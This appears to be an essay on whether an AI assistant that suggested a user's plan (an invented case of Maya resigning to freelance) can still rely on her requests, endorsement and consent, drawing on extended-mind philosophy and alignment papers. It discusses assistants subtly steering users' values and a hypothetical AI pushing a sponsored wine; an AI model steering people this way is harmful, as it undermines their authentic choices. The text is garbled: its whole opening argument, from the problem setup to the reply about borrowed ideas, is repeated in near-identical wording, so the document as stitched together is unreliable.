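# When AI Assistants Become Part of a User's Thinking: Requests, Endorsement and Informed Consent

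## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

AI assistants are systems that converse and write using large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce new text. People use them to look things up and draft letters, and also to think through decisions such as planning a move, weighing a job offer or working out what to say to a partner. Providers, the companies that train and run assistants and can change or withdraw them, try to make assistants serve their users. This effort is part of AI alignment, the wider attempt to get AI systems to do what people intend, and it relies heavily on what users ask for, approve of and permit. This raises the question of how far providers can rely on those signals when the assistant has helped to form the wishes behind them.

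In an invented case, Maya works for a design firm. One evening she complains to an AI assistant about her hours, and among other things it suggests that she leave her job and go freelance. She had not considered this. Over the following days she works out, in her own words, which clients she might win, how long her savings would last and what she would do with her mornings. A month later she takes the plan to be hers. She tells the assistant that she wants to go freelance and asks it to write her resignation letter. When it asks whether to send the letter, she says yes.

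The worry is that the assistant treats Maya's words as information about what she wants, even though part of that information began as the assistant's own output. The suggestion was still reasonable, nobody lied to her, and freelancing may suit her very well.

### What the signals are for

Maya gives three user signals, or guides to what the assistant should do. Her instruction to write the letter is a request. Alignment work treats a request as evidence of an underlying wish. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave, asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want new content. Behind the immewdiate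 wish it also places final goals, such as having a program that works rather than one that only passes its tests. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, takes a similar approach. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the revision of October 2026, calls for models that look past the specific instruction to human intentions and values. *Our approach to the Model Spec* expects a model acting on a user's behalf to fill gaps in its instructions by itself, while keeping its side effects in the world under control. The more an assistant infers from a request, the more it matters where the underlying wish came from.

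Reflective endorsement is approval of a belief, desire or choice after considering it. Maya gives it when she says, after a month's thought, that freelancing is what she wants. Alignment researchers use it mainly to correct a cruder signal, people's ratings of replies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes the common training method, in which a second model learns to predict which replies people prefer and the provider uses its scores as the reward when training the assistant. The paper also shows how immediate approval can mislead. In feedback that users submitted on Claude, thumbs-up rates were above average for conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The usual remedy is to ask what the person would think with more time. Askell and colleagues, for example, accept forms of reliance that a person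 "would endorse on reflection". OpenAI's example, in a passage of the new Model Spec quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), is a user who might come to regret sending an angry email. The model may raise the point, but it should not treat its forecast of the user's later view as a decision the user has already made. Maya has already reflected for a month, and if the origin of her plan is a problem, that reflection has not solved it.

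Her "yes" is consent, which, unlike the other two, gives permission. Consent is informed when the person giving it is competent, understands what is proposed and is not under the control of others. Maya's informed consent entitles the assistant to act in her name on a matter that is hers to decide. Anthropic's document recognises a user's right to make decisions about things "within their own life and purview". Permission matters more as assistants do more. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots, always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps the user connects. The user gives a dot its goals and defines what it may do on its own.

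All three uses treat the signal as something a person sends to a separate system. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that work on controlling AI has assumed this separation without stating it, and that the assumption becomes harder to defend as assistants enter into everyday reasoning. They conclude that researchers should try to align the person and the assistant together, as one system, though they concede that nobody has directly validated their framework. Maya's case doesn't require that conclusion. The problem arises if the assistant helped shape the signal, because the signal is then weaker evidence about the person. Similarly, a lawyer who supplies a witness with an answer and then cites it as testimony has learned very little from the witness, even if the answer is true.

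### Role, memory and feeling

The phrase "become part of Maya's thinking" combines claims about the role the assistant plays, her memory and her experience. Some of these claims can be true while others are false.

Integration is how closely an assistant is built into a person's thinking. It depends on what the assistant does in that thinking, however the person feels about it. A rough way to judge it is to ask what happens to Maya's planning when the service goes down for a day. Integration comes in degrees. Some philosophers hold that a highly integrated outside resource can be literally part of someone's mind (the extended mind thesis), but we can ask how integrated an assistant is without deciding whether they are right.

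Source misattribution is a memory error in which a person credits an idea to the wrong origin, here mainly an assistant's idea to herself. Judging where a memory or idea came from, which psychologists call source monitoring, is fallible in just the situation Maya is in. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people produce short ideas and write a sentence on each, sometimes with a chatbot and sometimes alone. A week later, they asked the participants which ideas and sentences had come from the chatbot. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the person had elaborated on it, the odds of correctly identifying the idea's source were 95% lower than when the person had done both. This is a fall in odds, not in the percentage of correct answers, so someone who would otherwise be right nine times in ten would be right about three times in ten. The ideas were produced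 in batches of five and addressed impersonal problems such as plastic waste in the ocean. People may well remember the source of personal advice better, such as who first told them to quit their job.

The errors ran in both directions. The odds fell by 86% when the person had the idea and the chatbot helped with the sentence, so some people presumably gave the chatbot credit that was theirs.

Felt ownership is the experience that a thought or text is one's own, whoever produced it. It is a poor guide to where the thought or text came from, though it is easily mistaken for one. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages drafted by the assistant and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Those users apparently knew where the words came from but did not feel that they had spoken. Zindulka and colleagues also cite a brainstorming experiment in which using AI lowered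 people's sense of owning the ideas. So working with an assistant does not reliably produce the sense of ownership that Maya has. People can also feel ownership while accurately remembering an outside influence. Many can name the teacher who talked them into their profession and feel that the profession is no less their own.

Integration and misattribution also vary independently, as everyday examples show. The example that may need support is the habitual searcher who mistakes online information for their own knowledge. *Self++* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine abilities, cites evidence from Fisher and colleagues in 2015 that internet access inflates people's sense of how much they know.

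| | Source correctly attributed | Source misattributed |
|---|---|---|
| **Integrated** | Someone dials every number from the phone's contact list and will readily admit to knowing none of them. | Someone who searches the web all day counts what the searches supply as personal knowledge. |
| **Not integrated** | Someone tries a restaurant after reading one review, and tells friends about the review. | Someone sincerely proposes in a meeting an idea that a colleague mentioned once, weeks earlier. |

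Maya belongs in the right-hand column, but her row depends on how she uses the assistant the rest of the time, which the story does not specify. If she consulted it only on one bad evening and again a month later, she is like the person in the meeting. If she has consulted it on every decision of the past year, she is closer to the searcher. Her conviction that the plan is hers does not help to place her, since she would have it in both rows.

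### The reply from borrowed ideas

A sceptic will answer, with good reason, that none of this is new. People have always picked up ideas from books, friends and advertising and forgotten where they got them. A schoolchild may go into medicine because of a passing remark, and someone else may end a marriage because of a novel. Twenty years later they may have forgotten the remark or misremember the novel, but nobody thinks this makes the medical degree or the divorce invalid. If consent required wishes free of other people's influence, no one could ever have consented to anything.

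Advertising strengthens the reply because it is the least innocent of the three. An advertiser sets out to create a want, pays for research into how to do it and profits when it works. The sale is still valid even if the customer has forgotten the advertisement by the time she reaches the shop. We object to lies and threats in selling, and Maya's assistant used neither.

The argument also includes a positive account of what makes a plan one's own, which I think is its better half. On this account, ownership depends on what a person does with an idea once they have it. Maya, for example, did the sums and lived with the prospect for a month.

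## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

AI assistants are conversational and writing systems that run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text. People use them to look things up and draft letters, and also to help them think when they plan a move, weigh a job offer or work out what to say to a partner. Providers, the companies that train and run assistants and can change or withdraw them, try to make them serve their users. That effort is part of AI alignment, the wider attempt to get AI systems to do what people intend, and it relies heavily on what users ask for, approve of and permit. It is less clear how much providers should rely on those signals when the assistant has helped to form the wishes behind them.

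In an invented case, Maya, who works for a design firm, complains to an assistant one evening about her hours. Among other things, it suggests that she leave her job and go freelance, which she had not considered. Over the following days she works out in her own words which clients she might win, how long her savings would last, and what she would do with her mornings. A month later she thinks of the plan as her own. She tells the assistant that she wants to go freelance and asks it to write her resignation letter. When it asks whether to send the letter, she says yes.

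The specific worry is that the assistant uses Maya's words as information about what she wants, and part of that information began as the assistant's own output. Nothing has obviously gone wrong. The suggestion was reasonable, nobody lied to her, and freelancing may suit her very well.

### What the signals are for

Maya gives the assistant three user signals, or guides to what it should do. One is a request, her instruction to write the letter. Alignment work treats a request as evidence of an underlying wish. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave, says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, and someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want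 new content. The constitution also distinguishes the immediate wish from the final goal behind it, such as a program that works rather than one that only passes its tests.

OpenAI takes a similar approach in its equivalent document, the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the revision of October 2026, calls for models that look beyond the specific instruction to human intentions and values. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says a model acting on a user's behalf should fill in details missing from an instruction by itself, while controlling its side effects in the world. The more an assistant infers from a request, the more it matters where the underlying wish came from.

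Reflective endorsement is approval of a belief, desire or choice after considering it. Maya gives hers when she says, after a month's thought, that she wants to freelance. Alignment researchers use reflective endorsement mainly to correct a cruder signal, ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes the common training method, in which a second model learns to predict which replies people prefer and its scores then serve as the reward for training the assistant. Immediate approval can mislead. In feedback that users submitted on Claude, the researchers found above-average thumbs-up rates for conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

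The usual remedy is to ask what the person would think with more time. Askell and colleagues accept forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage from OpenAI's new Model Spec about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may mention this possibility, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's later view as a decision the user has already made. Maya has already had a month to reflect, and if the origin of her plan is a problem, reflection has not solved it.

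Her "yes" is consent, which differs in that it gives permission. Informed consent comes from someone who is competent, understands the proposal and is not under the control of others. It entitles the assistant to act in Maya's name on a matter that is hers to decide. Permission becomes more important as assistants do more. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots as always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work across whatever apps the user connects. The user sets a dot's goals and defines what it may do on its own.

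All three uses treat the signal as something that passes from a person to a separate system. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) argues that work on controlling AI has assumed this separation without stating it, and that the assumption gets harder to defend as assistants become part of everyday reasoning. It concludes that researchers should try to align the person and the assistant together, as one system. Maya's case doesn't require going that far, and the paper concedes that nobody has directly validated its framework. But if an assistant has become part of a person's reasoning, the signal it gets from that person may partly reflect what it supplied. Similarly, a lawyer who gives a witness an answer and then cites it as testimony has learned very little from the witness, even if the answer is true.

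### Role, memory and feeling

The statement that the assistant has "become part of" Maya's thinking combines three claims, about the role the assistant plays, her memory and her experience. One of these can be true while another is false, so they need to be considered separately.

Integration means how deeply an assistant enters into a person's thinking. It depends on the role the assistant plays there, however the person feels about it. A rough way to judge it is to ask what happens to Maya's planning when the service goes down for a day. Some philosophers hold that an outside resource can literally be part of someone's mind (the extended mind thesis), but we can ask how integrated an assistant is without settling whether they are right.

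Source misattribution is a memory error in which a person credits an idea to the wrong source, here mainly by taking an assistant's idea for her own. Psychologists call the processes by which people judge where a memory or idea came from "source monitoring", and these processes are fallible in Maya's situation. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people produce short ideas and write a sentence on each, sometimes with a chatbot and sometimes alone. A week later, they asked the participants which ideas and sentences had come from the chatbot and which were their own. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the person had elaborated on it, the odds of correctly identifying the idea's source were 95% lower than when the person had done both.

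The fall is less drastic than it sounds, because odds are not percentages of right answers. On that figure, someone who would otherwise be right nine times in ten would be right about three times in ten. The tasks also involved problems such as reducing plastic waste in the ocean, with five ideas for each, and people may well have a better memory of who first told them to quit their job. Errors occurred in both directions. The odds fell by 86% when the person had the idea and the chatbot helped with the sentence, so some people presumably gave the chatbot credit for their own contributions.

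Felt ownership is the experience that a thought or text is one's own, whoever produced it. It is a poor guide to where the thought or text came from, though it is easily mistaken for a good one. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages that the assistant drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Those users apparently knew where the words came from but did not feel that they had spoken them. Zindulka and colleagues also cite a brainstorming experiment in which using AI lowered people's sense of owning the ideas, so working with an assistant does not reliably produce the feeling that Maya has. People can also feel ownership while accurately remembering an outside influence. Many can name the teacher who talked them into their profession and feel no less that the profession is theirs.

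Integration and misattribution also vary independently, as everyday examples show. The example that may need evidence is the habitual web searcher who mistakes online information for their own knowledge. *Self++* (2026), a paper on human–AI symbiosis, cites evidence from Fisher and colleagues (2015) that internet access inflates people's sense of how much they know.

| | Source correctly attributed | Source misattributed |
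|---|---|---|
| **Integrated** | Someone dials every number from the phone's contact list and readily admits to knowing none of them. | Someone who searches the web all day counts what the searches supply as personal knowledge. |
| **Not integrated** | Someone tries a restaurant after reading one review, and tells friends about the review. | Someone sincerely proposes in a meeting an idea that a colleague mentioned once, weeks earlier. |

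Maya belongs in the right-hand column. Her row depends on how she uses the assistant the rest of the time. If she consulted it on one bad evening and again a month later, she is like the person in the meeting. If she has consulted it on every decision of the past year, she is closer to the searcher. We can't use her conviction that the plan is hers to choose the row, because she could have it in either one.

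### The reply from borrowed ideas

A sceptic will answer, with good reason, that none of this is new. People have always picked up ideas from books, friends and advertising and forgotten where they got them. Someone may go into medicine because of a passing remark they heard at school, or end a marriage because of a novel. Twenty years later they may have forgotten the remark or misremember the novel, but nobody thinks this makes the medical degree or the divorce void. Consent can't require wishes formed without anyone else's influence, because then no one would ever have consented to anything.

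Advertising strengthens the reply because it is the least innocent of these influences. An advertiser sets out to create a want, pays for research into how to do it, and profits when it works. The sale is still valid even if the customer has forgotten the advertisement by the time she reaches the shop. People object to lies and threats in selling, and Maya's assistant used neither.

The sceptic can also argue that what makes a plan one's own is what one does with the idea after hearing it. Maya did the sums and lived with the prospect for a month, and that work is hers whoever first suggested the plan. Researchers who worry about assistants accept a fair amount of this. Gutoreva and colleagues accept that humans have always used outside aids for memory and calculation, and that this has often reorganised mental work without causing decline. Sharma and colleagues hold that neither deference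 nor a change in behaviour is disempowering in itself, and that a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered. They count someone as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentic to their own values, or their actions are out of line with those values.

Maya could pass that test, depending on what "authentic" means, which is close to the thing in dispute. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A conversation with an assistant pushes this person, without their noticing, to rank economic needs above the environment. Sharma and colleagues count the person as disempowered even if that person has every fact about the forest right. Maya might resemble that person, or she might resemble the reader of a persuasive novel, and we can't tell which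 just from her having forgotten the source.

Discounting Maya's word is also a problem, because someone else would then be deciding whether she leaves her job. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. So anyone who thinks the assistant is special has to name a difference between it and the friend, the novel or the advertisement, and show that the difference matters for the signal in question.

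### What might differ with an assistant

Four features are plausible candidates. Each has some precedent in dealings between people, though it is hard to think of an earlier influence that combined all four. A feature that weakens Maya's consent might not affect her request.

An assistant can fit its output to one person, whereas a novel is the same for every reader. Gutoreva and colleagues point out that personalised systems build models of a user's preferences and habits of reasoning, and that these models develop along with the person. Providers encourage this up to a point. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revised Model Spec explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. If Maya wrote her notes on freelancing in the same chat, her answers to the assistant's suggestion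 could become evidence about her preferences, which would then shape the next suggestion. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that AI aids, unlike notebooks and calculators, are adaptive and capable, and so carry risks of dependency and of manipulation through the aid. Friends also adapt to each other, but a friend would probably remember having made the suggestion and might mention it.

The assistant is also present when Maya decides, whereas the novelist is absent when the reader files for divorce. Maya's assistant words the question about sending the letter, and if she has a last-minute doubt, it is the closest thing she can turn to. Unlike a book, it can then weigh the alternatives for her. A door-to-door salesperson is present in much the same way, and many countries give customers a few days to cancel such purchases.

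The assistant then carries out the decision. Someone who resigns without an assistant has to write the letter, read it over and hand it to a manager, and can back out at each step, whereas Maya only has to say one word. OpenAI describes a separate check before a dot acts. If such a check compares the action with what the user has permitted, it will block a letter Maya never approved, but it will let this one through because she approved it.

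Askell and colleagues describe layered control over Claude. Its provider, Anthropic, sets the outer bounds, businesses that build products on Claude customise it within those bounds, and users can adjust it further within the limits the businesses set. Users may be unable to see the business's instructions. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that anyone who unilaterally constrains, at scale, the cognitive environments that users have come to rely on owes those users an account, including of how they could consent or object.

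Provider control has some merit. Anthropic instructs Claude not to foster reliance against a person's genuine interest, and OpenAI says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Few advertisers publish anything similar. But these are statements of intent, and Anthropic admits that Claude's behaviour may not always match them. Providers can also revise them. A provider can even change the assistant between the evening of the suggestion and the day of the letter, and Maya might not notice, whereas a publisher cannot rewrite the copy on her shelf.

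## When an assistant counts as part of a person's mind

The extended mind thesis, whose best-known defence is *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), holds that things outside a person's body can be part of their mind. In principle, that could include an AI assistant. If Maya's assistant were part of her mind, a provider that changed it overnight would be changing her, and agreeing to the change would be closer to making up her own mind than to giving someone else permission.

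Clark and Chalmers begin with a small task, rotating shapes in the computer game Tetris. Players fit falling shapes into gaps, and they can rotate a shape in their heads or press a button that rotates it on the screen. Clark and Chalmers cite calculations by Kirsh and Maglio that mental rotation takes about a second, while choosing and using the button takes about 300 milliseconds. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. If a future player had a brain implant that rotated shapes as fast as the button does, most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job, and it is hard to say why being outside the skull should disqualify it.

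Philosophers call the general idea the parity principle. Under this principle, something in the world is part of a person's cognitive process when it does a job in their thinking that we would not hesitate to call cognitive if it were done inside the head. It doesn't have to be made of anything like brain tissue, because the comparison is between jobs.

### Otto and his notebook

Clark and Chalmers invented Otto to answer readers who accept all this about rotating shapes but still hold that beliefs and desires stay in the head. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, hears about it too, recalls the address and walks there. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she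 recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what a stored memory does for her.

Clark and Chalmers reject the view that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook. They argue that this view adds an unnecessary step about the notebook to every explanation of what Otto does, when nobody explains Inga's walk by citing her beliefs about her memory. They also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks there. If the two men believe different things about where the museum is, the difference is in their notebooks.

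"The Extended Mind" treats most of the remaining differences between Otto and Inga as shallow. Otto could lose his notebook to a thief, but Inga could also lose a memory by drinking too much. Otto has to look at a page, but a person whose memories appeared as text in their visual field would still be remembering.

To decide which other cases resemble Otto's, they list four features of his:

- **Constant availability:** where the notebook is relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
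- **Easy access:** he can get at the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement:** he accepts what he finds there without checking it.
- **Past conscious endorsement:** the information is there because he consciously approved it at some earlier time.

Clark and Chalmers doubt whether past conscious endorsement is necessary, because people may acquire ordinary beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever endorsing them. They say the other features certainly play a crucial role.

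### An assistant against the four conditions

In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet "likely to fail on multiple counts", unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Such users are more common now. Whether an assistant counts as part of a person's mind depends on who is using it and which of its outputs is in question.

Constant availability depends on how regularly a person uses the assistant, as well as on whether they can reach it. Maya's assistant meets this condition if she consults it before every decision. If she turned to it only on one bad evening, it is more like a guidebook that a tourist opens once, which Clark and Chalmers wouldn't count as part of the tourist's mind. Short outages don't matter much, since Otto's notebook still counts when he showers without it, just as Inga keeps her beliefs while she is asleep.

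Maya can easily reach an assistant on her phone, but it is less clear what that gives her access to. The museum's address is in Otto's notebook before he looks and will still be there tomorrow. An assistant generates its reply when she asks, and if she words the question differently next week, she may get different advice. Before she asked about her hours, there was probably no stored answer about her career that she could already have believed. An assistant is therefore more plausibly part of a process, like the Tetris button, than a store of beliefs, like the notebook.

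A person may endorse some of an assistant's answers automatically and question others in the same conversation. For example, someone may accept a corrected spelling without reading it and then argue for an hour about career advice. Maya did her sums before she accepted the plan, so she did not endorse it automatically, the way Otto endorses the entries in his notebook.

Assistants do worst on past conscious endorsement, since much of their value lies in producing things the user has not thought of. Maya had never considered freelancing. But if she once told the assistant how much she had saved and asked it to remember the figure, that record is much like an entry in Otto's notebook. The assistant may also keep notes that it inferred from her conversations and that she has never read. Those are more like entries someone else wrote in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would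 believe information that somebody had planted in his notebook, but decline to give a general answer.

They do allow that other people can serve the same role as the notebook. A waiter at a favourite restaurant might store a customer's beliefs about which meals the customer likes, and they suggest that this could even be an extended desire. The case would be harder, and closer to that of Maya's assistant, if the waiter had talked the customer into those meals.

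### Coupling and the embedded view

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about Clark's view. They ask why a pencil thought that two and two make four, and give the answer they think Clark is committed to, that it was coupled to a mathematician. They use the joke to accuse Clark of a fallacy, since two things can affect each other continuously without forming one thing of the same kind. A cyclist's legs push on the pedals and the road pushes back, but the road isn't part of the cyclist. They argue that a notebook can likewise be tightly connected to someone's thinking without being part of it.

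Adams and Aizawa object to treating the whole interaction between a thinker and their surroundings as cognitive when, in their view, only part of it is. They don't deny that thinking constantly involves such interaction, and they don't claim that cognition is confined to the brain by definition.

Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), where he argued that these objections do not undermine the case for the extended mind. A defender can answer that the pencil doesn't have to think to be part of a system that thinks, just as a single brain cell doesn't have to know the way to the museum to be part of a system that does. Clark and Chalmers also rest Otto's case on more than a causal connection, since they appeal to the function his notebook serves and the conditions under which it serves it.

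That reply seems right, but it leaves open whether the conditions are good enough. Adams and Maher take this middle position in *Cognitive Spread* (this is Zed Adams, not Aizawa's co-author Fred Adams). They deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, but they add that cognition spreads across a tightly coupled system only when the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it means and represents. Maya and her assistant don't obviously meet this requirement. If the resignation letter contains a false statement, her manager will expect Maya to answer for it, so the arrangement looks like one responsible person using a tool.

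*Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (Rupert, 2004) contrasts the extended view with its main rival, the embedded view. On the embedded view, thinking depends very heavily on outside props, often in unexpected ways, but the thinker does not extend beyond the body. Rupert imagines someone who wants to speak to a friend, the only other living thing in the room. This person can look for signs of life, and doesn't need to match a detailed mental picture of the room against a memory of the friend's face. Using the room this way saves mental work, and psychologists should study how, but it does not make the room part of anyone's mind. Rupert compares this to the German invasion of Poland, which nobody can fully understand without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, even though that economy was not part of the invasion.

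Rupert's most telling argument concerns the condition that a person must have consciously endorsed the information in the past. Clark and Chalmers are half inclined to drop this condition. Without it, Otto would already believe the correct phone number of every person listed, including thousands of people he has never heard of, because anyone with a telephone can ring directory enquiries, get a number easily and accept it without checking. This is absurd, so the extended mind theorist has a reason to restore the condition. But conscious endorsement happens inside the head. If an outside record becomes a belief only after an internal mind has endorsed it, the internal mind has a special status after all, and it is natural to say that it is using the record as a tool.

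The theorist can accept that special status, because the thesis requires only that some parts of the mind lie outside. Rupert grants this, but thinks it removes much of the reason to prefer the extended view to the embedded one, which departs less from what people already believe. He also considers an added requirement, suggested to him by Lycan, that the person must at least have caused the outside record to exist. He objects that someone can create an enormous database with one keystroke, perhaps through a program that gathers material from the internet to suit that person's inputs, without having grasped anything in it. A person who asks an assistant for a long report and files it unread is in nearly the same position.

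Clark and Chalmers also argue that "belief" ought to cover Otto because the wider notion explains more. Rupert tests this on memory. In conversation, speakers keep a running record in their heads of what each has said, and anyone who tried to keep it in a notebook would constantly have to turn pages. If internal and external storage behave so differently, psychologists lose information by putting them in one category. An assistant that supplied words through an earpiece would be much faster than a notebook, so this contrast may shrink. That wouldn't affect the telephone argument, which applies more strongly to assistants than to directory enquiries because assistants can answer many more questions.

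### What language models add

Clark sees generative AI as a continuation of what people already do. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he writes that it is "our basic nature" to build thinking systems that mix biological and non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how people think about AI's threats and promises. That is a reason not to panic about Maya, but it doesn't settle whether her assistant counts as part of her mind.

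*ChatGPT, extended* (2025), which Clark wrote with Smart and Clowes, describes Digital Andy, a language model that answers questions about the extended mind by retrieving passages from an external store of Clark's writings. They ask whether Digital Andy is itself an extended system. The model has Otto's role and the store of writings has the notebook's, so any extension belongs to the machine and not to its user.

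Hernández-Orallo and Vold, in *AI Extenders* (2019), come closer to Maya's case. They define a cognitive extender as an outside element, physical or virtual, that is coupled to someone so as to enable or improve their thinking, and whose benefit is lost entirely if the element is removed. Losing it can leave the person worse off than before they had it, because their own ability has withered in the meantime. An AI extender is a cognitive extender that runs on AI. It must be constant, accessible and reliable, but the user doesn't have to accept its output automatically. They also note that the parity principle, which compares an outside process with one that could go on in the head, doesn't settle cases where a machine does something no brain could do.

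They use translation to distinguish extension from two similar things, outsourcing and internalisation. Someone who hands a whole novel to the machine has outsourced the work. Someone who studies the machine's output and learns a few elegant turns of phrase has internalised them and no longer needs the machine for them. Extension lies between these. The user works through the text with the system, lets it translate the easy sentences, translates the hard ones and corrects whatever makes no sense. The system must also lack autonomy; otherwise, the user and the system are collaborating. OpenAI's always-on dots would have trouble meeting that requirement.

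These distinctions apply to different parts of Maya's case. If she and the assistant went back and forth over the figures in her budget, that was extension. The resignation letter was outsourced. The idea of going freelance was internalised, because it is now in Maya's head and would survive if the service closed tomorrow. This idea raises the worry about user signals, so that worry arises even if the assistant isn't part of her mind.

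Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think that older theories of extension miss something, because a notebook doesn't generate suggestions. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they call a process "midtended", between intended and extended, when a generative system's contributions become part of a person's intentional making of something and the person keeps some sense of being its author. In their example, a conference speaker can't find the word for what is wrong with the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker takes it up. The speaker does hold that opinion and makes the word their own, although someone else produced it. Otto's notebook only supplied the address of a museum he had already decided to visit, whereas in a midtended process the system helps to form the intention itself.

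Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo compare this to clay that anticipates the potter's hands and starts to shape itself. It also changes what a person can infer from a smooth experience. Someone who stops noticing an ordinary tool and attends only to the task has usually integrated it well. But Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements during play. The player may really feel that the movement flows without interruption, but that feeling doesn't show that the racket is partly directing the action.

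By their own account, most use of chatbots isn't midtended. They rank interactions by how finely the contributions interlock. Exchanging finished texts or whole paragraphs counts as conversation, while midtention starts at a finer scale, with single words or movements. By this measure, Maya's evening was a conversation. Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) later apply the term more broadly in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, to emails and papers in which a person uses parts of a model's text. They call this "doing-with", in which people reach a fairly fixed goal by a fairly open process, and contrast it with "doing-for", in which the model carries out an instruction. The letter fits one or the other, depending on how much of it Maya edited. The first evening fits neither very well, because she started without a fixed goal and came away with the beginnings of one.

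Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's most worrying example is a diner who hesitates over the wine while wearing AI glasses. The glasses have data on the diner's tastes and what is on the table, and at the right moment a voice names a wine whose maker has paid for the promotion. The diner might have chosen it without help, but might equally have chosen either of two others. They conclude that someone can still feel like the author of a choice that isn't fully authentic. The example is imaginary, so it shows what could happen but not how often it does.

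Another proposal places the influence earlier still. Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Gutoreva and colleagues draw on work by Chiriatti and colleagues, who add a "System 0" for AI that filters and arranges what people encounter before they start to deliberate. A recommendation feed is the standard example. When Maya began her month of thought, freelancing was already among her options, but a transfer to another team may never have come up. This observation is useful, but employers, newspapers and parents also determine which options people consider, and nobody counts them as a system of the person's own thinking. Gutoreva and colleagues describe System 0 as a theoretical proposal that has not yet been tested directly.

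They themselves go furthest and argue that researchers should align the person and the AI as one unit. They think people first treated AI as a tool, then as a social partner, and that it has now become part of the self. Within the unit, the person remains responsible for setting goals and making value judgments, while the AI finds patterns, combines information and explores alternatives. This division is hard to apply to Maya, whose goal came from the AI's side. If the unit's goals are whatever the person sets, the framework needs a way to tell when the person has really set them.

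Gutoreva and colleagues suggest that researchers could measure how closely a person and an AI are joined by calculating the statistical dependence between their decisions over repeated interactions. This measure would be equally high whether the assistant had learned Maya's tastes or Maya had absorbed the assistant's. They also acknowledge that the continuous, two-way integration they describe may occur only with sustained use or for certain tasks. Their description may fit someone who talks to an assistant all day but not someone who consults it twice a month.

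### To check or not to check

Otto doesn't check his notebook, and would have little to check it against, but a careful user checks an assistant's output. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that people should not accept language models' output automatically, because the models tend to express more confidence than is justified. It concludes that a model someone uses well is "consulted, not extended". The paper also names automatic endorsement as the main way that teams of people and AI go wrong, although the largest body of experiments it draws on mostly predates current language models.

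Better models weaken the part of this argument about factual errors. They have less effect on the part about how to live, because advice on whether Maya should leave her job can't be checked against a known correct answer.

Under the classic condition for extension, an assistant's output is part of a user's mind only if the user accepts it without checking. This excludes output the user has checked and counts ideas the user has never examined as the user's own. That is backwards for anyone who relies on user signals, because the users whose assistants best qualify as part of their minds are the ones whose statements reflect the least judgment of their own.

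Otto can accept a notebook entry without thinking about it today because he consciously endorsed it when he wrote it down. This past endorsement makes his trust reasonable, though it is the condition Clark and Chalmers were most willing to give up. A user has not already endorsed an assistant's new suggestions in this way.

One response is to relax the requirement of automatic endorsement a little. People sometimes doubt their own memories and go back to see whether they locked the door, but the memories are still theirs. By the same standard, an assistant could be part of someone's mind if the person accepts its output by default and checks it now and then. This is a fair correction, and it makes the choice between accepting output automatically and examining it a matter of degree. There is still a trade-off, because the output works less like memory as the person examines more of it, and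 they accept whatever they don't examine on trust.

Trust can also rest on a track record. Someone who has compared an assistant's train times with the station board for a year has, in a sense, examined them all in advance. For such facts the dilemma mostly disappears, at least until the provider changes the model. Maya can't build a similar record for advice about what to want. If she follows the advice and is happy, she still doesn't know how she would have felt if she had stayed in her old job, and her idea of a good outcome may have changed.

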